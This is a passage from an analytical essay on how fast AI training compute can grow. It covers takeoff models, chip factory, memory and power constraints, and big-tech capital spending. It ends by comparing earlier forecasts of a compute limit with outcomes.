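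Davidson estimates that the largest run's share of AI chips grew about 4.5× a year from 2012 to 2018. He expects slower growth after investors respond, because developers will have to spread training over many more chips and manufacturers may find it hard to switch production to AI chips. His "wild guess" is that the share will rise tenfold about every two years, which is 3× a year or a continuous rate of 110%. But when he adds up the sources of growth, he uses 75%, which is only 2.1× a year. The summary for Open Philanthropy has a similar inconsistency, describing growth of 3× a year as a rate of 72%. If the share can rise tenfold, it would reach its limit in 2.1 years at the faster rate and 3.1 years at the slower one.

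### Growth after the limit

At the slower rate, spending on the largest run grows 2.6× a year until its share reaches the limit. Spending then grows only 1.25× a year, because the developer can get more chips only as fast as the world makes more. Better chips and algorithms continue to help, but growth in the largest run's effective compute still slows from about 5× a year to about 2.5×, before any contribution from AI workers.

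Without improvements in algorithms, growth is slower still. The number of chips grows 1.25× a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.26× a year, doubling about every three years, so total computing grows about 1.6× a year. AI compute has recently grown much faster, at 3.3× a year.

More spending on hardware research would raise this rate, but slowly. Davidson finds that each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced about 5.2 doublings in the computing power of graphics processors per dollar. Because the total includes all past spending, higher spending makes little difference in its first few years. If annual spending starts growing 17% a year instead of 5%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing 10% a year.

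The table uses the 5.2 figure throughout and leaves out AI's own contribution to research.

| Time since investors responded | Growth of cumulative research (continuous rate) | Growth of computing power per dollar | Growth of total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4–5% | 1.3× a year | 1.6× a year |
| 8 years | 10% | 1.7× a year | 2.1× a year |
| Long run | 17% | 2.4× a year | 3.0× a year |

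Human researchers and ordinary investment therefore never bring growth back to 4× a year in this calculation. The long-run figure is too high, because the full model reduces the returns to research as chips approach physical limits.

### How much AI workers could add

AI could raise the growth rate by doing hardware research. Davidson assumes physical equipment accounts for 30% of the input to hardware research and thinking for the other 70%. If AI did all the thinking, 1% more AI computing would provide 0.7% more research input. A lasting 0.7% rise in cumulative input would raise computing power per dollar by 5.2 × 0.7%, or about 3.6%. Since this is more than the original 1%, each improvement would lead to a larger one, and growth would accelerate. The process would still take time because manufacturers would have to make the new chips first.

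Growth accelerates in this way as long as each doubling of research brings more than 1.43 doublings in computing power per dollar. Davidson's estimates for different periods range from 4.3 to 7.1, so growth would still accelerate if the returns to research fell a lot, but not if they fell to the average for the whole economy, which he quotes as one-third of a doubling.

AI has a smaller effect on the wider economy than on hardware research, because much of the economy depends on buildings, machines and vehicles. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers, with no additional physical capital, would raise world output about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

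The summary also gives median doubling times from the simulations. The last column below combines them with the model's rule that faster economic growth raises chip spending by the same amount. It assumes that investors have already responded to AI's value.

| Years before AI could do all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of computing power per dollar | Doubling time of world output | Implied growth of newly made computing |
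|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 21.1 years | 1.6× a year |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 8.4 years | 1.7× a year |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 2.9× a year |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 33× a year |

These figures are rough, because the medians for the two quantities can come from different simulations. The last figure is the rate at that moment, and the installed stock would grow more slowly. Even so, growth of 4× a year without a rising share occurs only in the last two years before AI can do all cognitive work. The model therefore predicts a slowdown when the largest run's share reaches its limit, unless AI is already close to full automation by then.

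AI's contribution still shortens the whole process a great deal. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI progresses from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in 5 years, compared with 14 years if AI workers contribute nothing.

Most of the acceleration has to come from research into better, bottleneck-free chips. If computing power per dollar instead kept doubling every three years, world output would have to grow about 2.6× a year for total computing to grow 4×.

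### A model in which investors look ahead

The Full Takeoff Model does not explain why investors spend what they do. Davidson describes its rules for investment before and after the wake-up point as "hacky". Epoch AI's later model, GATE, instead sets investment according to its return. In such a model, investors may build a chip factory years before AI can do much work if they expect the factory to earn enough later. The model doesn't need a fixed wake-up point, but its forecast depends more on what investors expect.

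Recent spending fits this approach better than a threshold of 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson values all human work at about $50 trillion a year, so 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth up to $3 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year in August 2026, yet Gartner expects AI data centres to account for $568 billion of chip revenue in 2026. Revenue may understate how much work AI could do, but heavy investment began before AI was earning trillions of dollars.

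Reviewing GATE in *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt credits it with a better account of how automation earns money that then pays for chip factories. His main objection is that its assumptions effectively ignore superhuman AI, which might greatly change how fast the industry can build factories, or even bypass the existing supply chain with a technology such as nanotechnology. He also notes that GATE does not seem to separate computing for research experiments from computing for training and inference, although he thinks experiments currently use more.

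When Greenblatt ran GATE, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the one he considers most likely. This comparison is with his own expectations, so it is not independent evidence that GATE's projections are too slow. He spent about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed some sections, so a closer reading might answer some of his objections.

### Objections to the Full Takeoff Model

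In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report objects that the model leaves out the time companies need to put new AI to use. If that delay can never fall below some minimum, growth cannot accelerate without limit. Davidson acknowledges the omission in his summary for Open Philanthropy, but expects short delays in AI research and chip production because these activities face less regulation and less resistance from customers. His reply is stronger for research than for chip production, because a chip maker might adopt AI quickly and still need years to build a new plant.

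The reviewer also points out that nobody has properly tested the model against the past, and suggests starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following decade. Davidson considers the theory that links research spending to progress broadly consistent with the evidence and better than the alternatives, but not well confirmed.

The reviewer also objects to the way the model multiplies hardware by algorithm quality. In one comparison of two types of neural network, the advantage of the newer type grew with the amount of computation. If that is common, better algorithms help more on larger runs. AI could then progress faster than the model predicts while computing grows quickly, but a hardware slowdown would also hurt progress more than it predicts.

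Under the model's assumed link between training and automation, a higher computing requirement for the hardest tasks can lower the requirement for the easiest ones. The model sets the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks at half the distance from 20% to 100%, measured in powers of ten. Suppose researchers discover that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than they thought, while the requirement for 20% stays the same. The distance from 20% to 100% grows from a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁷, and the requirement for 1% falls from a hundredth of the requirement for 20% to about a three-thousandth. Investors then respond sooner, even though the easy tasks have not become any easier. Davidson accepts that a different curve would change the results somewhat, but suspects that the distance from 20% to 100% matters more than the curve's exact shape.

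His treatment of prices matters more for total output. He assumes that a typical chip's price stays constant, so higher spending always buys more chips. He knows that strong demand will raise prices, but is unsure how much leaving this out distorts the forecast. Much of the growth in memory revenue in 2026 comes from higher prices, which suggests that the distortion can be large.

### What demand has achieved since 2023

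The modest version of the optimistic view is that demand raises chip output. The evidence for this is strong for AI chips, since both AI compute and TSMC's packaging capacity have grown rapidly.

There is less evidence that demand has greatly raised total chip output. Shipments of silicon wafers grew only about 5% in 2025, so the industry was not rapidly expanding its physical output, though wafer counts don't measure improvements in what each wafer can do. Gartner expects revenue from chips other than memory to grow 22% in 2026. That is close to the 25% a year that Davidson's continuous rate implies for chip production, but higher prices also raise revenue.

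The fall in phone shipments is further evidence that total supply has not kept up with demand. Supply may expand later, since factories ordered during a shortage take years to start production.

### Whether AI could sustain 4× growth

The stronger version is that AI will speed up research and the economy enough for machine learning's computing to keep growing 4× a year while its share of the world's total stays constant. There is little direct evidence for this. In Davidson's data, the computing power of graphics processors per dollar grew about 1.3× a year between 2006 and 2022, and Epoch AI's recent estimates are about the same. Hardware progress has not yet sped up in the way the stronger version requires, though this doesn't refute the model, in which extra research takes years to have much effect.

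Spending would also soon limit growth. If a dollar buys 1.3× as much computing power each year, computing power can grow 4× a year only if spending grows 3.1× a year. Davidson allows spending on chips to rise to 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion. Starting from Gartner's $568 billion for 2026, spending would reach that level around early 2029. To keep computing power growing 4× a year after that, hardware research would have to become much faster, or the world economy would have to start growing about 3.1× a year.

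In the simulations, growth of 4× at a constant share begins at most two years before AI can do all cognitive work. For that growth to begin by early 2029, full automation would have to follow by about early 2031. In the main set of simulations in the summary for Open Philanthropy, the probability of full automation by then is between 10% and 20%, and the median date is 2043. In a second set, which assumes that AI needs far less training, the probability is between 20% and 50%. Both sets date from 2023 and don't account for AI progress since then.

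## How fast chip output, power and spending can grow

Once machine learning can no longer take computing from other uses, it can grow only as fast as the world adds chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. The computing power of the AI chips that companies buy in a year grows by two factors multiplied together:

growth of new computing power = growth of spending × growth of computing power per dollar

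Epoch AI estimates that spending has been growing about 1.7× a year and computing power per dollar about 1.3×, so the amount of computing power bought would grow about 2.2× a year. This is much slower than the growth in OpenAI's computing power, which has been roughly 4× a year.

### The stock when spending slows

The installed stock of AI compute can grow faster than purchases for a while, because it is small compared with what companies are adding. The stock tripled in 2025, so the industry added two units for every one it had at the start of the year. If purchases grow 2.2× a year, the industry adds 4.4 units in 2026 and the stock grows 2.5×, from 3 units to 7.4. The stock then grows 2.3× in 2027, and its growth later settles at about 2.2× a year. Growth in AI compute would therefore slow from its recent pace even if purchases kept growing 2.2× a year.

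The 1.3× is a long-run average, and single years can differ from it widely. Newly installed computing power grew 2.7× in 2025, while capital expenditure at the large cloud companies grew only about 70%. If spending on AI chips also grew at that rate, each dollar bought 1.6× as much computing power as in 2024. Nvidia's new Blackwell chips may explain part of the difference, and other buyers may have raised their spending faster than the cloud companies.

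The next table shows the effect of slower growth in spending. It starts from the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 and assumes that purchases grow 2.2× in 2026. From 2027, it compares three rates of spending growth. In each case, computing power per dollar rises 1.3× a year and no chips are retired.

| End of year | Spending grows 70% a year (million H100e) | Spending grows 40% a year (million H100e) | Spending stays flat (million H100e) |
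|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2027 | 92 (2.3×) | 82 (2.1×) | 70 (1.8×) |
| 2028 | 207 (2.3×) | 161 (1.9×) | 110 (1.6×) |
| 2029 | 461 (2.2×) | 303 (1.9×) | 162 (1.5×) |
| 2030 | 1,024 (2.2×) | 561 (1.9×) | 229 (1.4×) |
| 2031 | 2,266 (2.2×) | 1,032 (1.8×) | 317 (1.4×) |

If spending stays flat, the stock still grows eightfold in five years, only partly because chips improve. If chips stopped improving in 2026 and companies kept buying the same number each year, the stock would quadruple, because five years of purchases at the 2026 level come to three times the stock at the end of that year. Retirements would reduce the eightfold rise to sevenfold if every chip lasted five years, and to about fivefold if every chip lasted three.

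If spending stayed flat, the stock's doubling time would therefore rise from about nine months in 2026 to more than two years by 2031.

### How much companies are spending

Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP and 3% of US GDP. Company guidance from the autumn is consistent with that estimate. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis on a German investor website, lists planned spending for eight companies, which totals about $973 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for $730 billion of it, and Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius for the rest. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out smaller buyers and all Chinese companies.

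The four largest spenders are running out of spare cash. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that they spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion.

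| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $77.3 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | about $140 billion | $35 billion | –$2.1 billion |

Reports disagree about how much cash Amazon burned in the quarter, and Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* puts it at only $7.6 billion. Alphabet's position is clearer. According to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), its operating cash flow was $42.3 billion, and its capital expenditure was more than a fifth higher. A $5.2 billion payment for a European fine made the quarter look worse than usual, but Alphabet had also burned cash in the previous quarter, for the first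 time in its 22 years as a public company. It still held $265 billion in cash and securities, so it can keep burning cash at this rate for some time.

Demand for the new capacity is real. Google Cloud has $561 billion in signed contracts it has yet to deliver, and Amazon's cloud division has $578 billion. Combined quarterly sales at the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose about 56% in a year, to $110 billion. But capital expenditure at the four companies rose 83% over the same period, and it cannot grow that much faster than revenue for many years.

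Investors have begun to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after it reported its results and its finance chief said that spending would rise significantly in 2027. Cai and Sriram (2026), in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, quote an investment officer who thought that spending of $300 billion could frighten the market. That would be a 50% increase, but Alphabet would have to spend about $340 billion to keep up the 1.7× trend.

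Amazon also plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion that year. This is 59% more than the four largest plan to spend in 2026, or 41% more if the bank's figure also includes Oracle. Both growth rates are below the 70% trend. SpaceX is the main exception. It plans to raise its spending from about $88 billion to $278 billion, mostly for its Colossus sites. If it does and the other seven companies raise theirs by 40%, spending by all eight would grow about 56%.

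### Whether money sets a ceiling

Companies can borrow to cover a gap between spending and earnings for some time. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. The rating agency Moody's has warned that the spending plans could weaken the companies' credit, as The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reported in July. Most of the companies have strong balance sheets, but another agency, S&P Global, has cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk.

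Bank of America expects the cloud companies to fall about $163 billion short of cash in 2027, which implies that their operations will bring in about $1 trillion. If that income then grows 30% a year and capital expenditure grows 70%, the companies would need about $680 billion of outside money in 2028 and $1.7 trillion in 2029. If capital expenditure also grows 30%, they would need only about $210 billion in 2028, roughly what they borrowed in the first nine months of 2026. Once lenders become reluctant, spending can grow only about as fast as the companies' income.

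World product sets a firmer but more distant limit. If AI capital expenditure grew 1.7× a year and world product grew 5% a year in dollars, that spending would equal about 2.5% of world product in 2028 and 6–7% in 2030. If spending grew 3.1× a year, the rate needed for computing power to grow 4× a year, it would pass 8% of world product by 2028.

Companies can also cut spending quickly. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reported in July that data-centre companies had indicated they might slow down if necessary. In October Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, although it was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow.

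### Longer waits for larger expansions

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI argues that growth will slow because larger expansions take longer. The table gives its estimates of the lead time, the period between planning an expansion and using it. The dollar figures are a single AI laboratory's total investment in computing. One factory costs much less than the $300 billion in the last row, which is the scale of investment at which the industry needs new factories.

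| What the expansion requires | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | less than $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
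| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes two years because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its equipment, and the chipmaker then has to install it and reduce defects. Building a new factory in the United States takes about two and a half to three years, not counting permits and preparation.

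A long lead time does not by itself slow growth. A developer certain of its returns could order five years of expansion at once. The first chips would arrive late, but capacity could then grow as fast as planned.

Growth slows when investors are uncertain. A thousandfold expansion costs at least a thousand times as much, so they would rather expand tenfold and see what the new models earn before deciding on the next step. Each step takes at least one lead time, so tenfold steps allow growth of at most 3.2× a year with a lead time of two years, 2.2× with three years and 1.6× with five.

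Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. It applies this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of computing at the time and was increasing it about 2.2× a year. If that growth rate held, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster to around 2035, reducing average growth to about 1.5× a year.

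The size of this delay is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding a year for each step would postpone the cluster by only 1.8 years. Epoch AI estimates about five years because it lets the delays accumulate as the developer expands. It is also inconsistent about how much each step adds, giving a year in most places but eight months in a passage on possible errors. It says the true figure could be four months.

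Epoch AI says investors may also learn about returns before a full expansion opens, through better benchmarks and more reliable rules for predicting a model's economic value. Developers can also shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have the money and by building faster. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, because it doubts that developers can shorten every stage enough.

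Chip buyers have committed well in advance. According to a TSMC statement reproduced by SemiWiki, the company now starts working with customers at least two to three years before production. PC Gamer's *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028* relays a South Korean report that customers had reserved all the capacity of a fourth Arizona factory, due to open by 2030, before construction began. Such early commitments weaken Epoch AI's argument as it applies to AI developers. They weaken it less for chip makers, which pay for the factories and bear much of the loss if demand falls before the factories open.

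### The factories TSMC is building

TSMC is expanding much faster than it used to. It has nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). It usually has four or five under construction, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

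Much of the new capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028. TSMC expects its capacity for the 2-nanometre family of processes to more than double in 2027. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) puts growth at 70% a year through 2028 for this family, which started from a small base in late 2025. New 3-nanometre factories in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, and a second factory in Arizona should do so in the third quarter of 2027 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026).

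TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for 3 nanometres because demand was higher than it had planned for, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. It is also converting some 5-nanometre equipment to 3 nanometres. Conversion is quicker than building a factory, but it reduces the supply of 5-nanometre chips, so total output rises by less than 3-nanometre output does.

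The expansion has not ended the shortage. UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026) reports that in October C. C. Wei of TSMC still described the gap between AI supply and demand as large. He also said CoWoS packaging was still in short supply, although TSMC was adding a lot of capacity every year.

A new factory ordered now can add little to chip output before the end of the decade. According to SemiWiki, Wei told investors that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". The total of three to five years is close to Epoch AI's estimate. A factory that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Until then, the industry can raise output beyond current plans only by upgrading and converting existing plants.

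Equipment makers are also struggling to keep up. *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that TSMC raised its forecast of its equipment purchases for 2026 to 1.5 times the original figure early in the year and to 1.9 times by July, and that suppliers were unprepared. TSMC's capital expenditure budget rose only about 15% in the meantime, from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, which suggests that it will receive or pay for much of the extra equipment after 2026.

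TSMC could afford to build more factories, but uncertainty about future demand holds it back. Its net income in the third quarter was about $23.7 billion, while Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts its capital expenditure at $13.8 billion. A factory takes many years to earn back its cost, and customers' plans are unclear beyond 2027. TSMC has sent teams to the United States to check whether cloud companies are building the data centres and securing the electricity that their orders imply. Wei was satisfied with what they found, but TSMC is still planning cautiously for 2027 because expensive components are hurting sales of consumer products.

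TSMC's budget for 2026 is about 50% higher than its spending in 2025. For 2027, analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion, which is 21% to 45% more than the 2026 budget. If cloud companies' spending keeps growing faster than investment in factories, more of the money will go into higher prices. This connects the two factors in the formula at the start of this section. For example, if factories can supply only 1.8× as much computing power in a year and buyers spend 1.8× as much, a dollar buys no more than it did before.

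Terafab, a chip factory project Elon Musk is developing with Tesla and SpaceX, could add supply from outside TSMC. Musk is aiming for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits the dates are very uncertain. TSMC has discussed using part of the site, on condition that it runs any factory it takes part in. Musk wants Terafab to operate its own facilities, and neither side has announced an agreement.

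### How much computing the new factories could add

The output of AI chips depends on the number of wafers, AI's share of them and the computing power per wafer. TSMC expects its revenue to grow 44% in 2026. Some of that growth comes from higher prices and a shift to more expensive processes, so 44% is probably an upper bound on the growth in its advanced wafers.

New processes fit modestly more computing onto a wafer. A14, which will follow TSMC's 2-nanometre family in 2028, should run 10% to 15% faster at the same power and pack nearly 20% more logic into the same area. Together these gains allow at most 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computing per wafer. Spread over the two and a half to three years of development, that is about 10% to 14% a year. With 44% more wafers each year, AI's computing output would grow about 1.6× a year at a constant share.

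To reach 2.2× a year, better chip designs and simpler number formats would have to raise output per wafer by a further 1.4× a year if AI's share of advanced logic stayed at a third. If that share rises to between 50% and 67% over three years, the rise contributes 1.14× to 1.26× a year, and designs and formats need to contribute only 1.1× to 1.2×. Once the share stops rising, designs and formats have to contribute the full 1.4×, unless TSMC expands faster than it currently plans. This calculation covers only logic and assumes enough memory for every chip.

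### Memory

Memory makers expect the memory shortage to outlast the current round of factory building. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reported in April that Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027. SK Hynix expects shortages through 2030. Both companies benefit when customers expect memory to stay scarce, since this encourages long contracts at high prices. But Samsung's record 72% profit margin is hard to explain without a real shortage.

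High margins give memory makers a reason to build, but they are wary because their industry tends to add too much capacity at once. Like makers of logic chips, they have to decide on a factory years before they know what its output will sell for.

Until new plants open, expensive memory could slow the growth of AI compute even if spending holds up. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in an H200 costs roughly $2,100. If the price of high-bandwidth memory rose by 350%, as the price of phone memory has, and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, a $25,000 H200 would cost about $7,300 (29%) more. That would cancel a normal year's improvement in computing power per dollar. High-bandwidth memory sells under longer contracts than phone memory, so its price may rise less, and Nvidia could accept a lower margin to keep its customers.

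### Electricity

AI's electricity use grows more slowly than its computing power because efficiency improves. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that computing power per watt grew about 1.3× per year.

At that rate of improvement, the power AI compute needs at full load would grow from about 20 GW at the end of 2025 to a little over 100 GW by the end of 2028 if spending kept growing 70% a year, or to about 57 GW if spending stayed flat from 2027. The higher figure is about 3% of the world's average electricity use, but reaching it would be difficult because it means adding nearly 30 GW a year, most of it in a few regions. Epoch AI notes that large American power plants of 0.1 to 1 GW have taken two to six years to build.

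Data-centre companies can afford to pay extra to get power sooner. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment, running constantly for a year, use about 12,700 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1,270, about 5% of the chip's price. Doubling the electricity price would cost the owner much less than leaving the chip switched off, so if the local grid cannot connect them in time, companies have good reason to buy generators or move to places with spare power.

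The wait varies widely between sites. The developer Crusoe aimed to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 GW within two years of starting construction, whereas Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, to take four to five. Channel NewsAsia's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reported in October that shortages of both advanced chips and data-centre power persisted across the industry. TSMC's teams, however, found that the cloud companies they visited had prepared their sites well. TSMC has an interest in believing this, but it could also lose billions if it builds factories for chips that its customers lack the power to run.

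### Which limit comes first

Chip supply is the limit for now, and memory is probably scarcer than logic chips. Buyers are accepting steep price increases, TSMC cannot meet all its orders, and factories not already under construction cannot open before 2029. The shortage limits the rate of growth but does not set a final level, because each new factory adds to output for many years. Power could also delay particular sites, but developers have more ways to work around a slow grid connection than a memory shortage.

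Money is likely to become the main limit next, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, when the cloud companies will have to borrow a growing share of what they spend. This limit comes closer to capping the level of spending, because the companies cannot spend far more than they earn and can borrow, although both will grow if AI brings in more revenue. If spending levelled off just as TSMC's new factories opened, chips would become cheaper, and the stock would grow somewhat faster than in the flat-spending column of the table.

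Total output can keep growing quickly after machine learning's share of computing stops rising, but growth looks very unlikely to speed up to 4× a year before 2029, because neither factory plans nor company budgets allow for it. Forecasts for 2027 imply that spending will grow by 40% to 60%. At the usual rate of chip improvement, AI compute would then grow a little more than 2× that year. Growth could pick up again around 2030 if chip makers order many more factories in the next year or two. Such a change would show up in TSMC's orders for lithography machines years before the extra chips reached a data centre.

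## What earlier predictions of a limit got right and wrong

Forecasters have predicted since 2018 that growth in AI training would soon hit a limit of money, chips or total computing. The trend that worried the first forecasters ended long before it reached the limits they named. Afterwards, the largest training runs kept growing about 5× a year.

### Tenfold growth a year

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", estimated how much computation researchers had used to train 15 well-known systems. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations in the network. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the days of training and by the chips' speed, which it assumed was about a third of their rated speed. Between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold,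 doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a training run and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip, but it didn't say when. The hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". It thought the trend could last several more years.

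Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, turned this into a calculation with dates. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. The computation in the largest run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. By his arithmetic, the cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in his formula makes these intervals 7% to 9% too long, which hardly affects the result.)

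Carey then set two spending limits. A private company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about as much as Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The US government might spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, matching the share of GDP it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach the private limit in 2022 or early 2023 and the government limit in 2023 or 2024. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper could add three or four years. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told a US House committee that he expected the trend to last another five years, a prediction Carey considered bold.

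Carey described his dates as upper bounds, and the trend ended well before them. A 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the size of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend implied about ten. The figures for two famous systems agree with this. AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days and the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.)

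A lack of money cannot explain the slowdown, because GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, less than a four-thousandth of Carey's limit on private spending. More likely, much of the earlier growth was a one-time gain. According to OpenAI, researchers rarely used graphics processors for machine learning before 2012, typically used one to eight of them until 2014, and only later learned to run hundreds at once. AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual end point for the trend because, according to Epoch AI, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computation on simulated games as on training the network.

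### Cost, chip supply and very large runs

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, projected OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time forward and named three things that could stop the growth.

The paper first projected cost, assuming a constant $450 per petaflop/s-day based on Google's cloud prices. The largest training run on the trend would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) by October 2022, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the run would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

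Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year. If the trend in demand continued, a single training run would need all the world's data-centre chips for three years by the end of 2025. Their count was much too high because they assumed that data-centre chips made up the same share of Nvidia's graphics processor sales by number as by revenue, although a data-centre chip costs far more than a gaming card. Their method gives Nvidia 28 million data-centre chips a year, while Epoch AI cites reported shipments of 2.64 million in 2022. But when demand doubles every 3.4 months, having a tenth as many chips brings the limit forward by only 11 months, to about January 2025.

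The third obstacle was coordinating many chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, which must constantly exchange results. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest models of 2021, used 4,480 graphics processors, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. Lohn and Musser called congestion between chips arguably the main impediment to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted developers could split the work much further.

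Engineers dealt with this problem faster than those experts expected. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s in 2024, and by February 2025 SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had the computing power of 200,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend in training compute to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. The trend had already broken, and they saw signs of this. Their trend line put the largest run at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared, more than five times the compute GPT-3 actually used.

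Their predictions about what would come next were less accurate. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised models than on large increases in computation, and advised the US government to invest in researchers rather than make computing power its main form of support. They calculated that training a hypothetical model with 100 trillion parameters would occupy 83,000 graphics processors for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered affordable for a nation-state. In 2025, xAI, a private company, trained Grok 4 with slightly more computation than that model would have needed. The run would have cost about half a billion dollars at August 2025 rental prices.

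### A return to the pace of hardware progress

*Projecting compute trends* (Epoch AI, 2022) used better data on training runs, covering more than a hundred models, and found that training computation had doubled every 6 months since deep learning took off, compared with every 20 months or so before. It then repeated Carey's calculation with the new growth rate. The fast trend could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly computing became cheaper, and the paper gave these cases weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. Growth would then return to the old pace, roughly that of Moore's law.

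Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths in which growth slows gradually. It described the results as projections of past trends rather than its best guess about the future. The median projection for the largest training run in 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶, which is more than three times the top of that range and nearly at the bottom of the range for 2030.

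The table compares the run sizes implied by the trends in these forecasts with the largest publicly known runs. Carey extended his trend to show that it would break, as did Lohn and Musser with theirs, so the large gaps in the first three rows support their main claim.

| Forecast | Date | Largest run on the assumed trend (operations) | Largest known run (operations) | Trend compared with outcome |
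|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | End of 2021 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, 2022) | 35 times too high |
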